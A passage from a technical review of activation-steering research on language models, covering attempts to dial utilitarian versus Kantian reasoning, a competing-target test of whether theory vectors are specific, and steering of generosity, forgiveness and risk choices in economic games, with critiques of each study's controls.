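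Removing parts of the method made the results worse. When the researchers took the states from explicit prompts instead of blocking, and still edited every qualifying layer, the average error in Llama 2 rose to 38.7 points. The utilitarian share never fell below 49%, even when they requested 0%. The error was 10.3 points when they edited only layer 17, and 15.9 points when they edited the output of the feed-forward network before it joined the residual stream.

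They also replaced Common Spatial Patterns with two other methods for finding a pair of directions. With contrastive principal component analysis, which looks for variation that is large in one group and small in the other, Llama 2 stayed at least 85% utilitarian at every setting. With partial least squares, which looks for directions that vary together with the group labels, it was 96% utilitarian when they requested 40%, 42% when they requested 20%, and close to 0% when they requested 0%.

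That last pattern seems to come from a badly scaled direction rather than a useless one. The answers covered almost the whole range, but most of the change took place between 40% and 0%. Shifting or rescaling the target for each pair of directions might have narrowed the gap between the methods. The comparison leaves out the plain mean difference, and none of the tests uses random directions.

Steering had little effect on general ability at most settings. Scores on maths problems, trivia questions and translation between English and French dropped noticeably only in Vicuna and Yi, when the requested utilitarian weight was near zero. GPT-4o rated the steered answers above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency in all three models. Steering made each token take 15% to 52% longer to generate.

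### What the percentage measures

All of these percentages depend on a strict answer format. The model first has to say whether the behaviour in the story is morally acceptable or unacceptable. It then gives a one-sentence reason that starts with "From a", the name of one of the two theories, and "perspective". The score comes from the model's probabilities for the token right after "From a":

U = p_uti / (p_uti + p_deo)

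Here p_uti and p_deo are the probabilities of the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology". Yuan and colleagues chose this measure because even human readers find it hard to judge how utilitarian free text is, and because the measure gives a continuous number without needing a second model to score the answers. Counting the theory names that the models wrote gave nearly the same percentages.

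A score of 70% therefore means that the model has a 70% chance of writing one name rather than the other. A vector that affected only the choice between these two words could get a perfect score. The method also uses the names from the start, since the researchers chose the units by their response to the names and took the states for u and d from answers that contained them.

The score does not measure verdicts, so a model could approve of the lie to the murderer at every setting and change only the theory it cites. The model states its verdict before it names a theory, so the name cannot have influenced the verdict. The edit could still have changed the verdict, because it acts on every token, but the study does not report how often the steered models called the behaviour acceptable. Yuan and colleagues write that they are targeting the perspective a model reasons from, not its judgment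 of right and wrong.

The dial also probably doesn't set a balance in the ordinary sense. Someone who cares mostly about welfare but also about duties will consider both in every dilemma. The steered model has to pick one theory each time, so at 70% it picks utilitarianism in about seven dilemmas out of ten and Kantian ethics in the other three. An answer that discussed both theories would be closer to what such a person wants, but it would break the required format, and the researchers discarded such answers when they counted how often the model named each theory.

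The researchers also tested whether the models' justifications matched the ethical theories they named. They recruited native English speakers from the UK and the US through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, to judge 100 answers from Llama 2 and 100 from Vicuna. The participants found a match in 81% of Llama 2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's.

So the theories named have at least some connection to the justifications. But a language model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" will usually go on to discuss consequences, whether steering or a prompt produced those words. The participants also saw the name before the justification, which may have made them more likely to find a match. Hiding the name and asking participants which theory the justification used would be a harder test.

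Mismatches between the theory an answer names and the theory its justification uses also affect calibration. Suppose that 81% of justifications match at every setting and that every mismatch argues from the other theory. If 70% of answers name utilitarianism, then 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.19, or about 62%, of the justifications are utilitarian. At a setting of 100%, the figure would be 81%. Steering can look much weaker when the reasons are scored directly. Xu and Sun scored them this way and found that directions between the two theories recovered only a small part of a prompt's effect.

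### Other dilemmas and a question without the names

The researchers ran several more tests on Llama 2 to check whether the results depended on the original stories. When they rebuilt the directions from a different set of 14,167 AITA stories, the results were similar, with an average error of 3.3 points. They also used DailyDilemmas, another collection of everyday moral problems, building the directions from 1,160 dilemmas and testing on 200.

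| Requested utilitarian weight | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on DailyDilemmas | 97.0% | 82.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 0.5% |

Steering worked well in the upper half of the range, but the score fell by 31 points between the 50% and 40% settings. The researchers built new directions from DailyDilemmas, so the test shows that the procedure works on a second dataset, but not that directions built from Reddit stories work on other dilemmas. The test also uses the same score, so it provides no new evidence about reasons or verdicts.

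The procedure could also set a balance between utilitarianism and justice, with a similar jump between 50% and 40%. The switch was less effective for this pair. Llama 2 still named utilitarianism 38% of the time when the researchers blocked it in favour of justice.

A small test in the paper's appendix is better evidence that the steering affects more than which theory the model names. The researchers asked Llama 2 which principle should take priority in general and required a one-letter answer. Option A was never to violate individual rights or duties, whatever the outcome, and option B was to maximise overall welfare, even if this sometimes meant violating a right. Neither theory's name appeared in the question. Across 495 sampled answers per setting, the model chose B 88% of the time at a requested weight of 80%, 47% at 50% and 13% at 20%.

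There is no obvious reason why a vector that only promoted the word "utilitarianism" would do this. But B was always the utilitarian option, so the edit could have changed the model's preference for the letter. All 495 answers also respond to the same question, which asks the model to state an attitude, not to decide a particular case.

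## Testing a vector against the vector for the rival theory

The dial in *Where Paths Split* controls which theory a model names. Xu and Sun used what they call the competing-target test to find out whether steering changes the reasoning itself. They built a vector for Kantian deontology and another for utilitarianism in exactly the same way, scored every answer for both theories, and used each vector as the control for the other.

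### What a random vector cannot rule out

A "Kantian" vector in this study comes from two prompts about the same dilemma. One asks the model to apply Kantian deontology, and the other asks only for a decision and a short explanation. Only the first prompt asks for an ethical theory. As with the bus timetables in the toy example, the vector could therefore work by making the model argue more like a moral philosopher of any school.

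Suppose an evaluator gives each answer two scores from 0 to 1, one for Kantian reasoning and one for utilitarian reasoning. The table shows invented scores for two pairs of vectors.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No vector, or a random one | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| General pair, "Kantian" vector | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| General pair, "utilitarian" vector | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Specific pair, "Kantian" vector | 0.6 | 0.3 |
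| Specific pair, "utilitarian" vector | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Both "Kantian" vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.2, while a random vector doesn't change it. A researcher who measured only this would call both successful, even though the rival theory's vector raises the score just as much as the general one. Comparing with a random vector doesn't reveal this, because a random vector doesn't come from an instruction and so lacks the effect that the two theories' vectors share. Xu and Sun note that Shi and *Where Paths Split* both attribute a vector's effect to the theory or framing in its name without using a rival vector as a control.

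Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use linear algebra to raise a similar doubt. For small edits, a matrix J converts a change in the model's state into a change in its output scores. If J v₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ are different vectors with the same effect. In two models, they used two methods to build vectors for five traits, such as politeness. The two vectors for a trait had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The most extreme case is weaker evidence than it looks, because if two vectors that point in roughly opposite directions lead to the same sentiment, perhaps neither had much effect.

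### Selectivity and specificity

Let Y_F(q) be an answer's score for theory F when the researchers apply q, which can be a vector or an instruction, and let Y_F(0) be the score without it. The effect of q on that score is

Δ_F(q) = Y_F(q) − Y_F(0)

For a target theory t and its rival r, selectivity is how much more q raises the target's score than the rival's:

Sel(q) = Δ_t(q) − Δ_r(q)

Specificity compares the target's score under the two vectors:

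Spec(t) = Y_t(v_t) − Y_t(v_r)

In the invented table, selectivity and specificity are both zero for the general pair. For the specific pair, the Kantian vector's selectivity is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3, and its specificity is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The test's result is the average specificity of the two theories. It always equals the average selectivity of the two vectors, because the unsteered scores cancel out of both averages and leave the same four steered scores.

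Averaging the two specificities matters because one vector may be stronger than the other. Suppose neither vector has any content specific to its theory, but the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.3 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.1. The specificity is 0.2 for Kantianism and −0.2 for utilitarianism, and the average is correctly 0. Averaging doesn't fully correct for the difference in strength if one score responds more than the other. If the utilitarian score responds only half as much as the Kantian score, the two vectors raise it by 0.15 and 0.05. The specificities are then 0.2 and −0.1, and the average is 0.05 even though neither vector has any specific content.

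### Scoring and the margin of 1/12

A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each free-text answer and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria for each theory. The criteria are whether the answer uses the theory's standard, whether it applies that standard to the dilemma, and whether the application supports the conclusion. The score for each theory is its total divided by six. An answer gets no credit just for naming a theory or reaching the verdict the theory would recommend.

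One rubric point changes the score by 1/6, so the margin of 1/12 (about 0.083) is half a point. Xu and Sun chose this margin because it is also the smallest improvement over the unsteered answer they would consider useful.

A small experiment can easily find no significant difference between two vectors that do differ. The researchers therefore calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound on the average specificity and concluded that the average was below the margin only if the upper bound was too. An estimate of 0.02 with an upper bound of 0.05 passes, but the same estimate with an upper bound of 0.12 counts as undetermined. A second statistical test, which flips the signs of the results for individual dilemmas, had to give the same result.

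### Prompts and vectors on the same dilemmas

The dilemmas came from two public collections, MoReBench and MoralChoice. The researchers used 64 dilemmas to build the vectors, four others to settle the details of the experiment, and eight more for the main test. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, adding the vector at layer 20 of 32 to the last token of the prompt and every token of the answer. For each theory they built 24 vectors per model, varying the method (mean difference, principal direction or probe), the source of the dilemmas, the sample, and whether the instruction came before or after the dilemma.

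For comparison, the researchers instructed the models directly, either naming the theory or naming and defining it. The first three rows of the table show average specificity, which has a maximum of 1.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Instruction that also defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Vectors, highest upper bound | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
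| Identical answers from rival vectors, dose 1.5 | 20% | 19% | 59% |
| Identical answers from rival vectors, dose 3 | 5% | 8% | 31% |

In every model, all six combinations of method and positive dose were below the margin.

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo recommended following the policy and mentioned honesty, fairness and the risk of harming an innocent student. The evaluator scored this answer 0.83 for both theories. When the prompt named Kantian deontology, OLMo made the same recommendation but argued from universal laws and respect for the student, and the scores became 1.00 for Kantianism and 0.00 for utilitarianism. Steering with either vector at dose 3 changed only the last few phrases of the unsteered answer, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

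Any consistent evaluator has to give identical answers the same score, so those scores don't depend on the choice of evaluator. But identical answers are rare in Llama and OLMo at the higher dose. In Qwen, about two thirds of them also match the unsteered answer word for word, so neither vector changed the answer.

The low doses weaken the main result in the same way. Even the largest dose was a sixth to a half as long as the average change that the instruction causes at layer 20, which Xu and Sun call the natural norm. In a separate analysis of these results, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12 in 14 of 15 cases. Two vectors that barely affect either score cannot be very specific, so the main test is at least as much evidence that the vectors were weak as that they were interchangeable.

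Tests at higher doses are more informative. At the natural norm, the mean-difference vectors had an average specificity of 0.03 in Llama and 0.02 in OLMo and Qwen. At twice that norm, it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.14 in OLMo and 0.05 in Qwen. Several of these estimates are too uncertain to rule out a true value at or above the margin, so small differences between the vectors remain possible.

OLMo's 0.14 is above the margin, but both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian vector by more. This looks more like one effect at two strengths than two different effects. The answers also lost more coherence or accuracy than the researchers allowed, and 0.14 is only about a sixth of what prompting achieved in the same model.

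Eight dilemmas is also a very small sample, so the researchers repeated the test of the mean-difference vectors at dose 3 on 24 more. Over all 32, the average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen, and none of the upper bounds exceeded 0.035. The small number of dilemmas is therefore unlikely to explain the result at that dose.

The choice of layer could also have mattered, since earlier steering studies usually tuned it for each model. When the researchers built and applied vectors at other layers, one of the 24 combinations of model, layer and dose reached the margin. It was at layer 26 in Llama and had an average specificity of 0.09. The Kantian vector there lowered the utilitarian score and raised the Kantian one, but the utilitarian vector barely changed either score. The effect did not reach the margin at the nearby layers they tried.

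The usual checks on a vector would not have caught the problem. On the four dilemmas the researchers used to settle the details, three sets of vectors raised their own theory's score by 0.09 or 0.10 and met every requirement for usefulness. On the eight test dilemmas, the same vectors lowered that score by 0.02 to 0.07.

### The shared part and the specific part

Xu and Sun explain the similar effects by splitting the Kantian vector v_K and the utilitarian vector v_U into a shared part s and a specific part d:

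s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

Adding these gives v_K = s + d, and subtracting them gives v_U = s − d. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c, then

|d|² = (1 + 1 − 2c)/4 = (1 − c)/2

|s|² = (1 + 1 + 2c)/4 = (1 + c)/2

With a cosine of 0.87, |d|² is 0.065 and |d| is about 0.25. The specific part therefore has a quarter of the vector's length and 6.5% of its squared length. The shared part has about 97% of the length and 93.5% of the squared length. (The squared lengths add up to 1 because s and d are perpendicular. The lengths themselves don't.)

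The real cosines were close to this, at 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. Two vectors for the same theory were less similar when one was built with the instruction before the dilemma and the other with the instruction after it, with cosines of 0.72 in Llama, 0.84 in Qwen and 0.70 in OLMo. A Kantian vector was therefore more similar to the matching utilitarian vector than to a Kantian vector built with the instruction on the other side of the dilemma.

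The theory-specific part is small, but larger than chance would usually produce. The choice of theory accounted for 4% to 6% of the vectors' squared length. When the researchers randomly swapped the Kantian and utilitarian activations within dilemmas, this share rarely exceeded 0.2%.

The split also explains why the test gives such low numbers. For small edits, suppose that adding a vector v makes an answer more Kantian relative to utilitarian by g·v, where g is a fixed list of numbers. The Kantian vector's selectivity toward its own theory is then

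g·(s + d) = g·s + g·d

and the utilitarian vector's selectivity toward its own theory is

−g·(s − d) = −g·s + g·d

The average of the two is g·d, so the shared part cancels out. When d is a quarter as long as the vector, the pair is only about a quarter as specific as a full-length edit along d.

This formula assumes that effects grow in proportion to the edit. It also predicts that, among the vectors for one theory, those pointing further along the separating direction are more selective. The researchers found this only for the Kantian vectors in Llama, only for the utilitarian vectors in OLMo, and for neither theory in Qwen. But there was little selectivity to predict at these doses.

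### Whether the shared part is a request

To find out what s represents, the researchers recorded activations under several other instructions. In one, they told the model to apply an ethical framework but didn't name one. In another, they added a paragraph unrelated to morality, matched in length to the definitions of the theories. In every model and at every layer, s was closer to the direction for the unnamed framework than to the one for the irrelevant paragraph. Vectors for virtue ethics and for two theories that base morality on agreement also shared a large component with the Kantian and utilitarian vectors.

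The steering results also count against the idea that s merely represents a longer prompt. A vector built from the irrelevant paragraph left both scores unchanged. Vectors built from instructions that only named a theory had effects similar to those of vectors built from full definitions.

Xu and Sun conclude that s represents a request to apply some framework. It isn't limited to ethics, since the part shared by their vectors for an economic and a legal perspective had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with s. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* instead relates what the theories share to how much the model endorses something.

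The interpretation of s as a request to apply some ethical theory fits the models' answers less well than their activations. Such a request should presumably increase both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, but steering with s alone moved answers toward Kantianism in all three models, with a seventh to a third of the selectivity of prompting. This shift was clearly larger than the one from a random vector of the same length only in OLMo. Steering three layers at once with either the Kantian or the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score in every model.

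The scores may have had little room to rise. The unsteered answer about the cheating student already scored 0.83 for both theories, so a request to reason ethically could hardly have raised those scores. Dilemmas on which unsteered models give few moral reasons would test the interpretation better.

### A calibration on optimism and pessimism

Perhaps no pair of steering vectors could pass this test. To check, Xu and Sun built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone from the same dilemmas and had evaluators score each answer for both tones. The cosine between the two tone vectors ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. If the two vectors are equally long, d is 50% to 63% as long as either vector, compared with about 25% for the ethical theories.

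| Average specificity | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tone vectors, natural norm | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tone vectors, twice the norm | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Theory vectors, twice the norm | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The tone vectors passed the test in every model at twice the natural norm, and each moved the answers toward its own tone. Their effect was 25% to 40% as large as the instruction's, and the answers were at least as coherent as those the instruction produced. The test can therefore detect a vector that affects its target more than the rival.

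The smaller shared part may not fully explain the difference. A model can sound optimistic by choosing more cheerful words, but to reason like a Kantian it has to find a relevant principle, apply it to the facts and connect it to a decision. Adding a fixed vector may work better for sounding optimistic than for Kantian reasoning, whatever the two vectors have in common.

### Steering along the separating direction

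Removing the shared part and steering along d alone should help if the shared part is the problem. The researchers tried this with the difference between the mean Kantian and utilitarian vectors. At its natural norm, this vector was only about a tenth as selective as prompting. A random vector as long as the original theory vectors was equally selective, because disturbing the model lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one.

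Stronger steering worked better. When losses in coherence and accuracy stayed within the limits, steering along the separating direction achieved between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors of similar length. At eight times the natural norm, Llama and Qwen reached just under half of prompting's selectivity, but the quality of their answers fell too far, and OLMo kept generating text until it reached the length limit.

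Even this partial success depends on the scorer. The researchers had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, score many of the answers. In Llama and OLMo, the effect of steering toward Kantianism along this direction was zero or negative by Claude's scores.

Averaging over dilemmas doesn't fully explain the weak effect. The researchers also took the difference between a model's states with and without an instruction on one dilemma, and added it while the model answered the same dilemma. This did no better than the average vector.

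They then replaced the state of the last prompt token at every layer with its state under the full instruction. This reproduced the instructed model's probabilities for the next token, but not the answer that followed. Average specificity was between −0.02 and 0.02. In Llama, the replacements for the two theories produced the same answer in 9 of 16 cases.

The reason is probably that a model with an instruction in its prompt can use it again for every new token, because the attention heads bring in information from the instruction's tokens. Those tokens are missing when the researchers change only the last position. Xu and Sun suggest that steering may have to supply something like them, as prefix tuning does by training artificial states that the model can attend to as if they came from earlier text. The study did not test this or any other trained edit, so its results don't rule out that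 some form of steering could separate the theories.

### How far to trust the scores

Claude scored 720 answers per model in the main experiment, and it agreed with Qwen3.5-27B much more closely on utilitarianism than on Kantianism.

| Agreement between the evaluators | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, utilitarian score | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Correlation, Kantian score | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
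| Claude's average Kantian score minus Qwen's | −0.26 | −0.39 | −0.34 |

Qwen3.5-27B's scores may have been too high. It gave 0.83 for Kantian reasoning to the unsteered answer about the cheating student, which is based on fairness, honesty and due process but doesn't mention universal laws or using people as means. No human readers checked the scores.

Both evaluators found the main contrast, in which the instructions separated the theories but the mean-difference vectors fell below the margin in every model. They disagreed about whether those vectors raised or lowered the utilitarian score in OLMo and Qwen. They also agreed so little on what counts as Kantian reasoning that they could easily have missed a small increase in it.

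The scores also don't measure what the model decides. In the case of the murderer at the door, the two vectors could produce equally Kantian and equally utilitarian explanations even if only one made the model more willing to lie. The test would then show no difference between the vectors, although most people asking for advice would care more about the decision than the explanation.

Researchers could apply the same test to verdicts by giving the model dilemmas on which the theories conflict and comparing how often it chooses each option under each vector. They would also have to check that a vector doesn't just make the model favour a particular letter or word. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checks this by keeping the vector fixed and changing which labels stand for the answers.

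### Why prompts did badly in the earlier study

Prompting was far better than steering in Xu and Sun's experiments but worse in *Where Paths Split*. The results are compatible because Xu and Sun always requested a single theory, while the prompts in *Where Paths Split* stated percentages. At 100% and 0%, those prompts produced errors below 0.1 percentage points in both Llama 2 and Vicuna. At percentages in between, errors reached 30 points in Llama 2 and 39 in Vicuna.

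The steering methods also differ. Dual Logit Calibration moves the state along the difference between two directions chosen to distinguish the theories, so it should avoid much of the shared part that dominated Xu and Sun's main vectors. It also acts on most of Llama 2's layers instead of one.

The two studies probably differ most in what they counted as success. *Where Paths Split* scored models only on which theory they named, while Xu and Sun gave no credit for naming a theory.

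Even so, a name in the model's own answer may influence the reasons that follow it, since Xu and Sun found that just naming a theory in the prompt had a large effect on the reasons. Researchers could test this by running the dial without the required opening phrase and scoring the reasons with Xu and Sun's rubric. If the dial works mostly through the name, much of its effect should disappear.

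## Steering generosity, cooperation and risk-taking in economic games

Xu and Sun scored the reasons models gave, not their decisions. Economic games measure decisions directly. The rules state what each option pays each player, so a researcher can work out which preferences would lead to the model's choice. Most of the games here require a single choice, so they test preferences rather than the pursuit of a goal over several steps.

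### What a choice reveals

In the dictator game, one player receives $100, decides how much to give to a stranger, and keeps the rest. The stranger has no say, so a gift reflects generosity, fairness or concern for the other person rather than strategy (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025).

A simple model converts the gift into a weight on the stranger's welfare. Suppose that money matters less to people the more they have, and the player chooses the gift x that maximises

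log(100 − x) + w·log(x)

where w is the weight on the stranger. The best gift is x = 100w/(1 + w). A selfish player has a weight of 0 and gives nothing. A utilitarian has a weight of 1 and gives $50.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A selfish player defects whatever the other does. Now suppose a player also counts w times the other's payoff. If they expect the other to cooperate, they value cooperating at 3 + 3w and defecting at 5, so they cooperate if w is above 2/3. If they expect the other to defect, they value cooperating at 5w and defecting at 1 + w, so they cooperate if w is above 1/4.

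If steering makes a model give $50, it may have raised w, or it may only have made the model more likely to write "50". Changing the payoffs helps to separate the two. Suppose the stranger now receives $4 for every $1 the player gives up. A player who wants equal payoffs gives $20, which leaves both with $80, and one who wants the largest total gives everything. A model with a habit of writing "50" still gives $50. (So does a player with w = 1 in the formula above, because the multiplier only adds a constant, so one altered game may not be enough.)

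### An altruism vector in six games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from moral dilemmas rather than games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 dilemmas on topics such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. Qwen answered them under five instructions to put others first and five to put self-interest first. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. The vector is the mean difference in layer 20 activations between the altruistic and self-interested answers.

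They tested it in the dictator game, the prisoner's dilemma and four others:

- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of $100, and both players get nothing if the responder rejects it.
- In the trust game, the money a player sends triples, and the recipient decides how much to return.
- In the fishing game, two players share a lake, and the stock collapses if they catch more than 100 fish in total.
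- In the apology game, the model has previously cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay back.

In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a dose of 3. In the formula above, this raises w from 0.18 to 1.22, so the steered model would give the stranger's payoff more weight than its own. The model also cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma. The reasons it gave changed too, with the word "kind" appearing an average of 1.1 times per answer at a dose of 3, compared with 0.02 without steering.

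The dilemmas are a good source for the vector because they probably contain few sums of money to divide, so the vector is unlikely to represent a particular number. But the study reports no random-vector control, and the unsteered gift was low enough that disrupting the model could raise it. If steering made the model choose amounts at random, for example, the average gift would rise toward $50. Negative doses beyond −2, which should have made the model more selfish, also raised its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions, but disruption could also explain this result.

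### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

The model's language sometimes changed much more than its choices. In the apology game, raising the dose from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half.

Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way, but steering with it raised the forgiveness rating while making the model's choices less forgiving. In one trust game, where the other player had previously kept all the money, steering toward forgiveness lowered the amount the model sent. With strong steering, the model wrote about rebuilding trust cautiously and sent around $30. Without steering, it tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and focus on what it might gain. In another game, the model could pay $5 to make someone who had taken too much lose $15, and its choices also became less forgiving as the rating rose.

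A small first payment can be a sincere way to restore trust, so the lower amount doesn't prove that the model became less forgiving. But it shows that rating the text can't replace measuring the choice.

Choices also depend on what a player expects from others. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from instructions to expect altruism from other people. This vector changed the model's predictions of the other player's behaviour more than the first altruism vector did. A larger payment in the trust game could therefore come from greater generosity or from a belief that the other player will return more.

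### Features that change how much a model gives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that affect how much money it gives away. They used two prompts that differed only in calling the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model had to reply with only a whole number. It gave an average of 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% when the prompt contained neither word. The two prompts therefore mostly contrast selfishness with the model's normal behaviour.

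The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find 2,048 features that consistently distinguished the two prompts, including in variants with other wordings and with $20, $70 or $128 to divide. They then compared how active these features were on two groups of other tasks, classifying 328 as relatively more active on maths and reasoning problems and 327 as relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions.

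To test whether the features affect the gift, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Changing the 328 reasoning features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the other group and 0.6 points for an equally large random sample of the unclassified features. The reasoning features therefore affect the gift, and the number of features changed does not explain their larger effect.

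The researchers combined both groups into a steering vector for each layer:

f = Σ Δfᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and Δfᵢ is how much more active it was under the generous prompt. They used this vector in other games without further adjustment. In the trust game, adding it raised the average investment from 16.4% of the money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the investment to 2.8%. Adding it also raised contributions to a shared fund.

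### Generosity or larger numbers

This vector is more likely than the one from moral dilemmas to reflect a preference for certain numbers, because Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write its answer. The difference in activations between the prompts can therefore include the difference between preparing to write "50" and preparing to write "0". Some of the features directly promote tokens such as "0" and "zero", or "50" and "split". The features that are active on maths problems may also partly represent numbers. The variants with other sums make a preference for "50" itself less likely, since half of $70 is $35, but they don't rule out a preference for half or for larger numbers.

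In most of the new games, the more generous answer is also the larger number, so the results can't separate these explanations. The ultimatum game is more informative when the model plays the responder and gives the smallest offer it would accept. Positive steering raised that number. Rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so someone who cares more about the proposer's payoff has no reason to demand more. Altruism alone therefore can't explain the increase, but a stronger concern for fairness or a tendency to write larger numbers could.

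We can't tell from the name "altruism" which change to expect here. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) counts accepting an offer in the same game as altruistic, so its altruism probe points toward accepting smaller offers. But a completely selfish responder would also accept any positive offer.

Zhang and colleagues used three puzzles with whole-number answers to test whether the vector changes every number the model writes. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering barely changed the answers, so the vector doesn't affect all numbers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and steering that is strong enough to change a free choice might not change an answer the model is confident in. Dividing $100 between a safe and a risky investment would be a better comparison, because it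 has no correct answer and affects nobody else. The researchers included this task to see whether social and risk preferences are related, but they plot the result in an appendix without discussing it.

They also tested versions in which the recipient got $0.25 or $4 for every $1 given. Positive steering raised the amount given at both rates, as both explanations predict. They don't discuss whether the steered model gave different amounts at the two rates, which would be more informative.

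### Steering the effect of a character's gender or age

To simulate people, researchers often give a language model a character and ask it to play a game. Ma (2026), in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models’ Decision Making in Social Simulation*, uses steering to change how strongly details such as the character's gender and age and the framing of the game affect the model's decisions in the dictator game.

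Ma computes the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's activations between, for example, a male and a female character, and removes the part this vector shares with the vectors for the other variables. He then adds the part of the remaining vector that lies along the direction of the decision to the model's activations. This can substantially change how gender relates to giving, but part of that effect follows from the method, because adding any vector that points toward larger gifts should increase giving, whether or not it came from gender. Ma cautions that being able to control the model doesn't show that it behaves like the people it simulates.

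### Lotteries and impossible risk preferences

In a lottery, the researcher can check whether any risk preference could explain the choice. Fan and colleagues offered Llama-3.3-70B either 50 tokens for certain or a 50% chance of n tokens, and raised n from 10 to 180. Suppose x tokens are worth xᵃ to a player. The player is indifferent when 0.5·nᵃ = 50ᵃ, which gives

n = 50 · 2^(1/a)

A risk-neutral player has a = 1 and starts to gamble when n passes 100. A cautious player has a smaller a and waits for a larger prize. No positive a gives a switching point of 50 or less, because the gamble would then pay no more than the guaranteed amount.

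| Method | Prize at which the model switched to the gamble |
|---|---|
| No steering | about 125 |
| Prompt saying that it slightly likes risk | 20 to 25 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, two strengths | about 75 and 65 to 70 |
| Probe direction, range of doses | about 30 to 200 |

The prompt made the model give up 50 guaranteed tokens for a chance at 20. A taste for risk can't explain this or the probe's switching points below 50. The options were always called "Safe Option" and "Risky Option", so the model may simply have chosen the word that matched its instructions. The probe was also trained on activations from just before the model chose between those names.

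A risk preference can explain the feature results, but so could a moderate push toward the word "Risky", if the model still responded to the size of the prize. The features came from a search for labels about taking risks, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Giving the options neutral names would test it.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used letters instead of descriptive names. They asked Gemma-2-9B to choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, kept the winner, replaced the loser with a random gamble, and repeated this 3,000 times. If the model prefers the new gamble z′ to the current one z with probability

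π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

then the share of time each gamble survives reveals its attractiveness, π. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts this attractiveness from the model's activations, and used the regression weights as the steering vector.

The vector was tested on four choices between a gamble and a certain amount, two of them about losses. One choice was between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5. The vector made the model choose the gamble more often at positive doses and less often at negative ones. A vector from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety" had little effect, so risk vocabulary alone doesn't seem to be enough to change the choices. That comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the risk words included "loss" and the safe words included "gain".

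It is less clear that the vector represents a taste for risk. People prefer a higher chance of $100 whatever their attitude to risk, so attractiveness reflects expected winnings as well as risk. Vectors from the same procedure also affected judgments that involve no gamble. With positive steering, the model called stealing a cable TV connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A more favourable view of whatever the prompt describes could explain both results. The researchers chose the layer for each task based on the size of the effect, and they don't describe swapping the letters that label the four test choices.

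### Controls that would separate a preference from a habit

| Change to the game | Prediction if the preference changed | Prediction if a habit changed | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different payoffs | The choice responds to the payoffs | The same number or word returns | Zhang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues |
| Asking how much to keep | A more generous model writes a smaller number | The number still rises | Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and Zhang |
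| Renamed or swapped options | The choice follows the payoffs | The choice follows the name or position | Not reported by Fan and colleagues |
| New games | The change fits the new rules | The same kind of answer becomes more common | Zhang and colleagues and Sun and Zhang |

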